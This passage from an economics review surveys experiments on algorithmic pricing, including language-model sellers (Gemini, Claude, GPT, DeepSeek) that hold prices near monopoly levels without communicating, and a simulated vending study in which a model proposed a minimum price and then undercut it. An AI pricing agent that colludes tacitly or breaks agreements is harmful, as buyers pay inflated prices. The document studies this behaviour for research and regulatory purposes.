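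The collusive division of profit doesn't seem to carry over as neatly. Martin and colleagues note that when Calvano and colleagues gave their pricing agents unequal costs, the less efficient seller gained proportionally more. With costs of 1 and 0.5, the ratio of its profit to its competitive profit was about 27 percent higher than its rival's ratio. Both sellers still did well, with a collusion index of about 0.76.

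Both that result and the Cournot study assume that the two sellers run the same algorithm with the same settings. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) dropped this assumption in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs, sorted them by how well they colluded and how well they resisted exploitation, and matched them with new rivals in the logit market. Each seller chose a type of policy and how fast that policy would keep learning. The researchers then looked for equilibria, pairs of choices that neither seller would want to change alone. They scored the choices after 10,000 periods, or about three months if sellers reprice every 15 minutes.

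When both sellers had a cost of 1, the equilibria had collusion indexes of about 0.7 and 0.5. When one seller's cost fell to 0.8, collusion did not persist. The low-cost seller did best with a policy that had learned to compete, since it had more to gain from undercutting, and the high-cost seller chose policies that were hard to exploit. This supports the older view that unequal costs hinder collusion, at least when each seller picks its software in its own interest. Luo and colleagues assume that each seller knows its rival's cost when it chooses, but real sellers would often have to guess that cost.

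## Four language models in one market: which raises the price and which profits

A seller that buys an AI pricing tool gets the language model its vendor chose, and its rivals' tools may run on different models. Lee tested how such sellers affect one another in the four-seller logit market described earlier, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Markets that included Google's Gemini tended to settle at high prices, but the top earners in those markets usually used another company's model.

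### What each seller sees and is told

The sellers ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. These were the cheapest models each company offered in September 2026, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest available level to make them roughly comparable. There were eleven line-ups: four in which every seller used the same model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with a seller on every model. Each line-up had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each run.

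The model receives a fixed instruction to act as the pricing manager of one firm and maximise cumulative profit over the long run. The instruction includes the number of sellers, the unit cost of 1, the allowed price range of 0 to 5 and the fact that the game will last an unknown number of rounds. It omits the demand formula and doesn't mention undercutting or coordination. In each period, the model also receives a table of the last 20 periods, with all four prices but only its own sales and profit. It replies with a price, a plan for the next period and an insight about what it has learned. The plan and the insight are limited to 40 words each, and together with the table they are the model's only memory. The sellers can't communicate.

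The design comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two GPT-4 sellers competed for 300 periods. One prompt repeated that long-run profit was the goal, and the other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Lee used a shortened version of the first prompt, so the experiment's wording already favoured high prices.

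### Four copies of the same model

The table shows the results for the uniform markets. The buyers' index is consumer surplus on a scale where 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the competitive one. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of its last 50 periods.

| Model used by all four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Buyers' index | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
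| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 | 0 |

Claude sellers settled on a shared price within 10 to 15 periods, always between 1.75 and 2.25. DeepSeek's average combines two kinds of run. In half of them, the sellers undercut one another a cent at a time until prices were near the competitive level, and in the other half they stopped at prices between 1.60 and 2.20.

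GPT has the highest average price in the table, even though its negative index might suggest fierce competition. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted up to between 2.80 and 3.20. At those prices, as in the earlier example with every price at 3.00, so few people buy that sellers earn less than they would under competition. The index is −0.15 if all four sellers charge 2.80 and −0.53 if they charge 3.20. In two other runs prices fell below cost, which also makes the index negative but is good for buyers. According to Lee, the GPT sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to rivals' prices, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last.

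Gemini sellers sometimes made a similar mistake and did not correct it. Lee writes that in four of their 20 runs, prices stayed at 3.00, which every Gemini seller posted in the first period. The number was probably smaller, because Lee also reports that sellers earned substantially more than the competitive profit in 18 of the 20 runs, and sellers at 3.00 earn less than half the competitive profit. The sellers' notes described 3.00 as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave, but a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned 0.54 instead of 0.03 while the others stayed at 3.00.

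### Why prices stop falling

Claude sellers always opened at 2.50, while DeepSeek sellers averaged 2.74 and GPT sellers 1.87. Prices in most markets therefore started above the monopoly price and then fell. Lee attributes the high prices in markets with Gemini to its sellers, which start highest and stop cutting while prices are still high. By about period 30, Gemini and Claude sellers have almost stopped changing their prices, and the market price stays near that level.

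The opening price can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek sellers opened higher than Claude sellers, yet prices ended much lower in the all-DeepSeek market than in the all-Claude one. How quickly sellers cut their prices seems to matter at least as much. In periods 2 to 30, DeepSeek sellers changed their prices in 77 percent of periods, compared with 50 percent for Gemini and 27 percent for Claude. When a rival newly undercut them, DeepSeek sellers cut their own price in the next period 63 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Gemini and 54 percent for Claude.

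After period 30, the chance of such a reply fell to 22 percent for Gemini and 18 percent for Claude. This measure misses slower replies, but they can't have been common, because Gemini sellers changed their prices in only 8 percent of the later periods and Claude sellers in 3 percent.

Prices stayed high here even though sellers didn't punish most price cuts, so it is puzzling that rivals didn't cut further. The Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, had learned to punish price cuts. If two Gemini sellers charge 1.85 and two DeepSeek sellers charge 1.79, one DeepSeek seller could raise its profit from 0.197 to about 0.26 by cutting its price to 1.51, provided the other sellers kept their prices unchanged.

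The models may have held back to avoid a price war. DeepSeek's notes used the phrase "price war" in 53 percent of cases, twice as often as Gemini's and more than ten times as often as Claude's or GPT's. Lee treats the notes as description only, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price. But when Fish and colleagues rewound their GPT-4 runs and replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model set substantially higher prices, so such notes affect behaviour at least in GPT-4. Unlike Calvano and colleagues, Lee did not force a seller to cut its price and watch the response, so it is unclear whether the models were avoiding retaliation or simply leaving a stable price alone.

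### What happens when sellers use different models

Lee measures the effect of mixing by comparing each mixed market's collusion index with the average index of the uniform markets for the same models. The table adds the same comparison for prices.

| Mixed market | Collusion index | Average of its uniform markets | Price | Average of its uniform markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
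| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four models | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

On the index, mixing raises collusion in markets with two Gemini sellers and lowers it elsewhere, but most of these effects are statistically weak. If mixing had no effect, seven independent tests at the 5 percent level would still produce at least one false positive about 30 percent of the time. Lee therefore applies the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six and so on. After it, none of the seven effects is significant on the main test. The drop in the four-model market comes closest, with its p-value rising from 0.017 to 0.117. That drop is just significant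 on a second, rank-based test (0.049). The small effect for Gemini with GPT is especially doubtful, because it was negative in the first ten runs and positive in the next ten.

All seven mixed markets had lower average prices than the average of their corresponding uniform markets, so the price data don't support the idea that Gemini generally makes mixed markets worse for buyers. Gemini with Claude has a higher collusion index mainly because only one of its 20 runs ended far above the monopoly price, compared with four in Gemini's own market. Sellers gained from avoiding those prices, and buyers were about as well off as in the average of the two uniform markets. But replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini sellers does hurt buyers, raising the average price from 1.51 to 1.82 and cutting the buyers' index from 0.76 to 0.32.

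A single model can also determine whether prices settle. They settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT sellers, but in only 11 of 100 runs with them. Among the runs without GPT sellers, markets with two models settled about as often as those with one. Prices settled in 19 of 20 runs when all the sellers were Gemini, but in just one of 20 when two GPT sellers joined them. GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals kept responding, so prices continued to change.

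### Who earns the most

In each two-model market, Lee compared the two models' average profits and expressed the gap as a share of the extra profit per seller that a monopoly would bring. The table adds Jain's index, calculated from each model's average profit.

| Two-model market | Model that earned more | Profit gap | Jain's index | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | Claude | 0.07 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
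| Gemini and DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Gemini and GPT | Gemini | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Claude and GPT | Claude | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The results form a consistent order of DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee says that the four-model market has the same order, but the figures for that market put Claude first. Based on each seller's own profit, Claude had a collusion index of 0.16, slightly above DeepSeek's 0.12 and Gemini's 0.09, while GPT's was −0.29. The 0.04 difference between Claude and DeepSeek could easily be chance, so the four-model market clearly shows only that GPT came last.

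Gemini ranks below Claude and DeepSeek in profit because of small differences in price. When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At exactly those prices, under the demand formula, each Gemini seller would earn a profit of 0.167 and each DeepSeek seller 0.197. The gap of 0.030 is a quarter of the 0.12 that each seller would gain if the market moved from competition to monopoly.

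DeepSeek sellers therefore earn 18 percent more in every period, with the same costs and equally good products. Jain's index is still 0.99 because it compares total profits, and a gap that is large relative to the monopoly gain can be small relative to those totals. Even when calculated on excess profit alone, the index is 0.98. If all four sellers had charged 1.85, each would have earned 0.187. Compared with that outcome, DeepSeek's lower price reduces each Gemini seller's profit by about twice as much as it raises each DeepSeek seller's, and buyers also benefit.

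Lee compares this to price leadership, in which some firms hold the price up and the others take advantage of it. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied a market of identical firms. Some of them jointly choose the price $p^*$, and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. Each leader produces $q_d$, each follower produces $q_c$, and $C'(q)$ is the cost of one more unit. The profits compare as follows:

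$$\pi_d = p^* q_d - \int_0^{q_d} C'(q)\,dq \;<\; p^* q_c - \int_0^{q_c} C'(q)\,dq = \pi_c$$

A follower earns more than a leader. It could produce as little as a leader and earn the same profit, but it produces more because each extra unit sells for more than it costs to make. The leaders limit their output to keep the price up. In the paper's numerical example, total demand is $n(1-p)$ and producing $q$ units costs $q^2/2$. With four firms, three of them leaders, the price is 0.58 instead of the competitive 0.50. Each leader earns 0.145 and the follower earns 0.169, while under competition each firm would earn 0.125. A leader that became a follower would be worse off, because the price would fall to 0.53 and its profit to 0.142.

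Gemini's sellers don't fit this model exactly. They lose out because rivals charge less, whereas the leader in the model loses out because followers sell more at the same price. A Gemini seller would also raise its profit from 0.167 to 0.187 if it gave up its lead by cutting its price from 1.85 to 1.79 and the other sellers kept theirs unchanged. The theory describes the division of profit quite well but doesn't explain why Gemini sellers don't cut their prices.

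Not every theory of price leadership predicts that the leader earns less. In *Collusive Price Leadership* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1990), which Lee also cites, the leader earns more than the follower, though the follower may still prefer to follow because the leader knows more about the market. But human leaders face a risk like Gemini's. In the Chilean pharmacy cartel analysed in *Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (2026), a firm that led a price increase could lose customers if its rivals did not join in.

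### Even profits, high prices

Gemini and Claude sellers divided profit almost evenly, with no meaningful gap in 14 of their 20 runs. But they charged about the monopoly price, so the buyers' index was −0.01. In the four-model market, Jain's index on average profits was lower, at 0.94, because GPT earned only about half as much as the others. The buyers' index was also 0.94, close to the competitive outcome. A regulator that looked only at seller fairness would prefer the market with Gemini and Claude, which was the worst of the seven mixed markets for buyers.

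Unequal profits don't guarantee low prices either. The pairing of Gemini and GPT had a larger profit gap than Gemini and DeepSeek, and it was worse for buyers. Some of the results that were good for buyers would also be hard to sustain, because the average price was below cost in three of the 20 runs with Claude and GPT and two of those with GPT and DeepSeek. Real sellers would eventually have had to raise prices or close. None of the four-model runs had an average price below cost. Ten ended near competitive profit, seven were partly collusive and three came close to monopoly profit.

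### Other prompts and stronger models

Lee used only one prompt, but differences in wording alone can make one seller a leader and another a follower. Fish and colleagues ran two sellers on GPT-4, giving one a prompt that stressed long-run profit and the other a prompt that mentioned lower prices. The first charged more, but the second earned more. Two of Lee's sellers could therefore probably switch roles if their owners wrote different prompts.

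In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction can also remove the high prices. Two GPT-5 mini sellers told to value future profit charged 57 percent more than the competitive price. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, they charged 29 percent below it. Sellers have little reason to add such an instruction, and an authority might not be able to check that they had.

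Results from the cheapest models may not apply to better ones. GPT-5 nano never settled in Lee's uniform market, but in a later test by Fish and colleagues, two sellers using the larger GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning charged an average of 1.79. Their profits imply a collusion index of about 0.43. That market had two sellers instead of four, which normally makes high prices easier to sustain, so the comparison is only suggestive. Keppo and colleagues tested copies of one open-weight DeepSeek model and found prices 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Lee's four DeepSeek sellers priced about 13 percent above that level, but four Claude sellers priced 44 percent above it, so the choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers.

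The leader doesn't always earn less. Keppo and colleagues also paired a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one. In the run they describe in detail, the larger model held a steady high price until the smaller one settled between 1.80 and 1.85, then undercut it at 1.75 and gained the advantage. Single runs in *How language model agents reshape price competition* likewise show one agent restoring a high price and others undercutting it, with the winner depending on the model. Stronger models also behaved opportunistically in a simulated vending business where they could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Lee expects the ranking of these four models to become outdated quickly but the pattern to last, with one model setting the price level, another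 preventing the market from settling, and followers earning the most. Other experiments give some support to the claims about the price-setter and the followers, but the evidence about instability comes from GPT-5 nano alone.

### Who should answer for the high price

Lee argues that liability is a problem because the firm whose software leads the price is not the one that gains most. A rule aimed at the leader would apply to a Gemini seller, which gained less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers that followed it, while a rule aimed at the firm that gained most would apply to a follower that, in Lee's words, "never raised its price at all."

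The contrast is real but somewhat overstated. Gemini sellers didn't raise prices in the usual sense, since they opened at 3.00 and came down, and most DeepSeek sellers also opened well above the monopoly price. In the example with prices of 1.85 and 1.79, the Gemini sellers still earn about twice the competitive profit. All four sellers charge roughly 50 cents more than the competitive price, so the six-cent difference between them is small by comparison.

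## Language models against conventional learning algorithms

Lee's sellers all ran on language models, but a shop that adopts one may face rivals that use older learning software. In October 2026, Martin Bichler and three colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested the two against each other in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Their language model earned 71 to 72 percent of the sellers' combined profit against each of four conventional algorithms, mostly by charging less. With a different set-up, the same model lost to another algorithm by the same margin.

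### A market where the lowest price wins every buyer

In the study's main market, two sellers offer identical goods that cost them 0.10 a unit. Buyers purchase 1,000 units each period from whichever seller is cheaper, or half from each if the prices are equal. No buyer will pay more than 0.36, so that is the monopoly price, and a monopolist would earn 260 per period. Most of the sellers choose among 21 prices, spaced 0.013 apart.

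If both sellers charge 0.139, each earns 19.5, but a seller that cuts to 0.126 gets every buyer and earns 26. If both charge 0.126, each earns 13, and a seller that cuts to 0.113 also earns 13, so it has no reason to cut. The competitive prices are therefore 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126. Buyers purchase the same amount at any price up to 0.36, so a higher price within that range only moves money from buyers to sellers.

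Bichler and colleagues set up Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two main ways. One, the point-price agent, follows the design of Fish and colleagues. Each period, it receives a raw list of data from the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices, and sets one price. It is prompted to maximise long-run profit.

The seller's program calls the distribution agent only once every 25 periods. The agent's input is a summary of the last 75 periods, with one row for each price it has charged, showing average sales and profit at that price. The input doesn't include the rival's prices, and the prompt is neutral. The agent returns a probability for each of the 21 prices, and the program draws prices from that distribution until the next call. A run of 2,000 periods needs 80 calls to the model instead of 2,000, which matters for a shop that sells cheap goods.

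### Undercutting rivals that are still exploring

The distribution agent faced four rivals, with ten runs against each. Exp3 picks prices at random but favours those that have earned more. BM-RM has no swap regret in the long run. UCB adds a bonus to the average profit of prices it has rarely tried, then picks the price with the highest total. PPO is one of the deep learners that Deng and colleagues tested. All four rivals learn only from the profit on the prices they charged.

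Over the full 2,000 periods, the distribution agent earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit against all four. In the last tenth of the runs, it had the lower price in 57 to 60 percent of periods and the higher price in 28 to 38 percent. For a split of 71 to 29, Jain's index is

$$J = \frac{(0.71 + 0.29)^2}{2\,(0.71^2 + 0.29^2)} \approx 0.85$$

Because the minimum for two sellers is 0.50, that split is less even than it sounds. The winner earns almost two and a half times as much as a rival with the same product and costs.

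Buyers did reasonably well, keeping between 72 percent (against BM-RM) and 84 percent (against Exp3) of the gains from trade in the last tenth of the runs. When both sellers used the distribution agent, buyers kept 95 percent. BM-RM has the strongest guarantee of the four algorithms, but *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* shows that a single seller with no swap regret may not be enough to bring prices down.

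The losing seller would not gain by copying the winner. Late in the runs against Exp3, the two sellers together earned about 42 per period, and Exp3 earned about 12 of that. Two distribution agents playing each other settle at around 0.113 and average 6.5 each, so a shop using Exp3 would lose almost half its profit by switching to its rival's software. The other three algorithms earned about 14 to 20, so a shop using one of them would lose even more. As in Xu's game between a rule and a learner, a seller may do best by using something different from its rival.

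Part of the language model's advantage probably comes from the rivals' settings. Exp3 chose a random price 30 percent of the time and BM-RM at least half the time, and neither explored less as the run went on. Against a rival that always chose at random, a seller that charged 0.23 every period would win half the sales and earn 65 per period. Even if BM-RM charged a competitive price whenever it wasn't exploring, the seller would still earn about 33 per period. The researchers picked these settings by how well each algorithm performed against a copy of itself, so a seller that expected a rival to undercut it quickly might choose different ones.

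To see how the distribution agent uses its summaries, Bichler and colleagues fitted a simple rule to its answers. The rule gives each price a score:

$$S_k = v_k - 0.018\,\phi_k - 0.096\,(k-m)_+$$

Here $k$ is the number of price steps above cost, $v_k$ is recent profit at that price as a share of monopoly profit, and $\phi_k$ measures recent failures to sell. The last term penalizes each step above $m$, the price the agent has lately used most. If sales stay the same, one step up adds 0.05 to profit, less than the penalty of 0.096. The rule therefore lowers prices readily and tries higher ones only through occasional small experiments. It also keeps more than half the weight on prices it has used recently.

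When this rule replaced the language model, final prices differed from the originals by 0.020 on average, compared with at least 0.033 for the other rules the team tried. The team proved that some sequences of rival prices leave the rule with regret that does not shrink to zero. If the language model behaves like the rule, it adapts quickly but has no guarantee of low regret against a rival that tries to exploit it.

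### Rivals that learn from every price

A seller that sees its rival's price in this market can work out what every other price would have earned. If the rival charged 0.256, then 0.243 would have won all the sales and earned 143, 0.256 would have earned 78, and anything higher would have earned nothing. Full-information learners use this to update their estimates for all 21 prices each period instead of just one.

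One full-information learner, coin betting, beat the point-price agent over 300 periods. It priced one or two steps below the agent's high prices and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods, the agent dropped its high price, and both sellers' prices gradually fell to about 0.19. Jain's index is again 0.85, but here the language model earned less than its rival. This result comes from a single run. The study did not test the distribution agent against full-information learners, so that agent's advantage could disappear against them too.

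A larger share of the profit doesn't always mean more money. The point-price agent earned about 42 per period against coin betting, with 29 percent of the profit. It took 75 percent against regret matching, another full-information learner, but earned only about 31 per period because prices were close to cost.

The point-price agent also did well against the rule of undercutting the rival's last price by one step, which had beaten Q-learning sellers in simulations by Wang and colleagues and by Xu. Here the rule earned only 16 percent of the profit, because the agent returned to 0.36 every five periods and then lowered its price ahead of the rule. For example, if the agent repeats the prices 0.36, 0.334, 0.308, 0.282 and 0.256, the rule responds to 0.36 by charging 0.347, but the agent has already dropped to 0.334 and makes every sale. The rule sells only when the agent returns to 0.36. This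 cycle would give the agent about 85 percent of the profit, close to the 84 percent in the actual run. In the logit market, where a small price cut wins only some of the buyers, the same two sellers stayed near the monopoly price.

The agent played against a rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after no sale, and it matched the rule's price. Equal prices split the market, so the rule made a sale every time and kept raising its price. Both sellers reached a price of 0.36 by period 21 and stayed there with equal profits, leaving buyers with none of the gains from trade.

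Keppo and colleagues paired a DeepSeek model with Q-learning agents that had already trained against one another. Prices did not settle within 1,000 periods. They ended 2 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8 percent above when it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues argue that a Q-learner can't interpret a language model's attempts to keep prices steady. Another possible explanation is that the Q-learner's table holds good estimates only for situations that came up with its old partner. Keppo and colleagues don't report which seller earned more.

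### How long the advantage could last

Conventional learners improve with time. Bichler and colleagues also ran seven of them against one another for 10 million periods, with exploration that decreased over time, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended at competitive prices. The clearest exception was UCB against itself, which stayed near the monopoly price. Pairs without a full-information learner took a median of about 640,000 periods to settle. If sellers change prices every 15 minutes, 640,000 periods last 18 years, and the 2,000 periods in the language-model runs last three weeks. The study therefore shows that language models have an advantage over inexperienced rivals, but many real rivals might stay inexperienced for as long as a product is on sale.

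Against a no-swap-regret learner such as BM-RM, a rival can earn no more in the long run than it could by committing to a strategy in advance. But *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that the rival can exceed this limit for a very long time. In the paper's example, the limit is 0, but the rival can earn $r/\epsilon$ per period while the learner's regret $r$ is below a small number $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a regret of 0.005 lets the rival earn 0.5 per period.

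The limit is also high in a market like this one. The optimiser studied by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues earned about 37 percent of monopoly revenue by committing to a distribution of prices. The distribution agent earned about 20 percent of monopoly profit against BM-RM, so the limit doesn't rule out a lasting advantage.

### Anchor-and-harvest

When language models with different set-ups competed, Bichler and colleagues often saw a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest. One agent holds a high price, the anchor, and its rival learns to price below it. The first agent then briefly cuts its price to capture demand before going back up. If the anchor is 0.36 and the rival charges 0.295, the rival earns 195 per period and the anchoring agent earns nothing. By charging 0.282 for one period, the anchoring agent earns 182, as much as it would earn in 14 periods of sharing the market at a price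 of 0.126. Returning to 0.36 then gives the rival a reason to raise its price again.

Unlike the Gemini sellers in Lee's experiment, the agent that sets the high price here sometimes takes its turn at the lower one.

The table covers the last 100 periods of seven 300-period runs. Each row is a single run, so the splits are examples, not estimates of what usually happens. The distribution agents in these runs updated every period instead of every 25.

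| Sellers | Do distribution agents see rivals' prices? | Profit shares (%) | Jain's index | Buyers' share of the gains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point-price, one distribution | Yes | 34, 66 | 0.91 | 2 |
| One point-price, one distribution | No | 29, 71 | 0.85 | 39 |
| One point-price, two distribution | Yes | 89 for the point-price agent, 11 for the others together | 0.42 | 93 |
| One point-price, two distribution | No | 100, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 95 |
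| Two point-price, one distribution | Yes | 61, 34, 5 | 0.68 | 96 |
| Three point-price | – | 42, 34, 23 | 0.95 | 38 |
| Four point-price | – | 25 each | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, the point-price agent charged 0.36 in all of the last 100 periods. The distribution agent matched it two-thirds of the time and charged one step less otherwise, which was enough to earn almost twice as much. When the distribution agent couldn't see its rival's price, it couldn't undercut so precisely. Prices moved in cycles and averaged 0.26, so buyers did better, although the split between the sellers was less even.

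Among the five markets with more than two sellers, buyers did best where profits were least even. The extreme splits arose because point-price agents could charge any price, while distribution agents had to use 21 fixed ones. A point-price agent could therefore charge 0.112, just under the fixed price of 0.113, and its rivals' only lower option was 0.100, which earns nothing. The agent that took all the profit earned only about 12 per period, while each of the four equal sellers in the last row earned 65.

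It is hard to predict which agent will take most of the profit. When a point-price agent with raw history was paired with one with a summary, the agent with the summary took 86 percent of the profit if it could see its rival's prices and 25 percent if it couldn't. Two similar runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with prices visible to both sellers. The agents split the profit equally when the model's reasoning was off, but the agent with raw history took 96 percent when reasoning was set to medium. These are also single runs.

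### What the agent sees matters more than how it answers

In the winner-takes-all market, two point-price agents kept prices high and buyers got only 15 percent of the gains, compared with 95 percent when both sellers were distribution agents. The set-ups differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues tried to separate the effects by starting with point-price agents in the two-seller logit market and changing one or more features at a time. They ran each version five times. The price index below is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

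| Change to the point-price agent | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Must choose one of 21 prices | 1.09 |
| Returns a distribution over 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Reads a summary instead of the raw history | 0.53 |
| Cannot see its rival's prices | 0.56 |
| Reads a summary and cannot see its rival's prices | 0.31 |
| Both of these, and returns a distribution every 50 periods | 0.14 |

Changing the form of the answer left prices at about the monopoly level. The index rose slightly above 1 partly because the versions with 21 prices have slightly different benchmarks. Changing what the agent saw roughly halved the index. The effect of the summary is more reliable than the effect of hiding rival prices, because all five runs with the summary fell below the original agent's range, while the runs with rival prices hidden varied from about 0.25 to 0.93. The last row is weaker evidence than it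 looks, because its score is based on only two decisions by each agent in every run.

The agents' notes suggest why. With a raw history and visible prices, agents discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes, such as how it might respond or how to avoid a price war. With a summary and hidden prices, they did so in only 3 to 6 percent, and most notes were about which of the agent's own prices had worked. A raw history keeps events in order, so an agent can see that its own price cut came just before its rival's. A summary that groups periods by price loses that order. Shortening the raw history to five periods didn't lower prices, which fits this explanation because five periods are enough to see a rival's reply.

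In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) studied two-seller markets in which Q-learning agents set prices and either kept the same rival throughout or switched rivals at random. Keeping the same rival raised average profit over training by 0.27 on the collusion index. Where agents couldn't see rival prices, the gap was still 0.52 at the end of training, although the researchers had not planned that breakdown in advance. This result gives marketplaces a reason for caution about hiding sellers' prices from one another.

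Threats don't explain this result, because the agents can't punish price cuts they can't detect. Arslan and colleagues suggest that when one seller tries a high price, its regular rival earns more in the same period at whatever price it is charging, and both then raise their estimates of what their current prices are worth. About half of the predictions from this idea were correct, so the explanation is still tentative.

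### When one seller sees more than the other

In March 2026, Keppo and colleagues published an experiment in which only one of two DeepSeek sellers could see its rival's past prices. The average price across ten runs was about 1.58, which was about 12.5 percent lower than the 1.80 average when both sellers could see each other's past prices and only 7 percent above the competitive level.

Their explanation is that a price cut is more tempting when the rival may not notice it. In their model, a seller keeps to the high price only if its discount factor is at least

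$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{\pi^{D} - \pi^{C}}{\pi^{D} - \pi^{C} + \rho\,(\pi^{C} - \pi^{N})}$$

Here $\pi^{C}$ is its profit at the high price, $\pi^{D}$ is its profit in the period when it cuts, $\pi^{N}$ is the competitive profit, and $\rho$ is the chance that its rival detects the cut. In the logit market with both sellers at 1.80, these profits are about 0.327, 0.364 (for the most profitable cut) and 0.223. The threshold is 0.26 if the rival always detects the cut and 0.78 if it detects one cut in ten. The prompts gave both sellers a discount factor of 0.95, so by this formula even a small chance of detection should have kept prices high.

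A seller in this market can also notice a rival's price cut without seeing the rival's price, because its own share of buyers falls. If both charge 1.80 and the rival drops to 1.55, the seller's share falls from 41 percent to 24 percent. The low price may therefore be due more to how the uninformed model behaved. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, that model chose 1.60 early on and kept it, while the informed seller tried a higher price before settling at 1.55.

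Keppo and colleagues don't report how profit was split, but it can be estimated for that run from the demand formula. The informed seller, pricing at 1.55, earns 0.277, and the uninformed seller, pricing at 1.60, earns 0.248. That is a split of 53 to 47, with a Jain's index above 0.99. Unequal access to data made profits slightly unequal, but it also left both sellers with less than the 0.327 each would earn at 1.80 and made consumer surplus almost 50% higher than at that price.

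The effect was smaller with a stronger model. When only one of two GPT-5 mini sellers could see past prices, they charged 42 percent more than the competitive price instead of 57 percent. Even the lower price was above the monopoly price. Information about demand can matter too. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, learning sellers earned less when only one of them could see changes in demand than when both could. The loss was 4.2 percent at a discount factor of 0.96 and 43.2 percent at 0.76. The uninformed seller treated its rival's adjustments to demand as attempts to undercut it.

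The better-informed seller earned slightly more in the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, but in the anchor-and-harvest run with hidden prices, the agent that couldn't see its rival's price took 71 percent of the profit.

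## Online retailers that change prices at different speeds

Real sellers set their prices at different times, unlike the sellers in most simulations. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that large US online retailers differ widely in how often they can change prices, and that the faster ones charge less. They argue that a difference in speed can raise every seller's price without collusion, and that the fastest seller gains the most.

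### Prices at five retailers

From April 2018 to October 2019, Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. They collected about 3.6 million prices and labelled the retailers A to E, without revealing which was which.

| Retailer | When it can change prices | Products repriced on an average day | Price compared with A, same product |
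|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several times an hour | 37% | – |
| B | Several times an hour | 9% | 6.6% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 0.8% | 9.6% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 33% higher |

Among products that all five retailers sold, the gaps were wider, from 16 percent at B to 40 percent at E.

A and B also responded to the slower retailers. Brown and MacKay compared weeks when D changed a product's price with weeks when it did not. In the three days after a change at D, A repriced the same product about 13 percent more often than it otherwise would, and B about 34 percent more often. This suggests that both retailers use software that tracks rivals' prices, although the economists never saw the software.

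### Why the slower seller charges more

Brown and MacKay explain their model with two sellers that have no costs. Each seller's sales are 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1. At the monopoly price of 1.50, each would earn 1.50.

Now suppose seller 2 can change its price at any time, while seller 1 must keep its price for a week. Whatever seller 1 charges, seller 2 then picks the price that earns it the most:

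$$p_2 = \frac{1+p_1}{2}$$

If seller 1 charges more than 1, this reply is always lower than seller 1's price, so the faster seller undercuts. Seller 1 knows this when it sets its price. It can therefore put seller 2's reply into its own profit:

$$\pi_1 = p_1\left(1 - p_1 + \frac{1+p_1}{2}\right) = p_1\,(1.5 - 0.5\,p_1)$$

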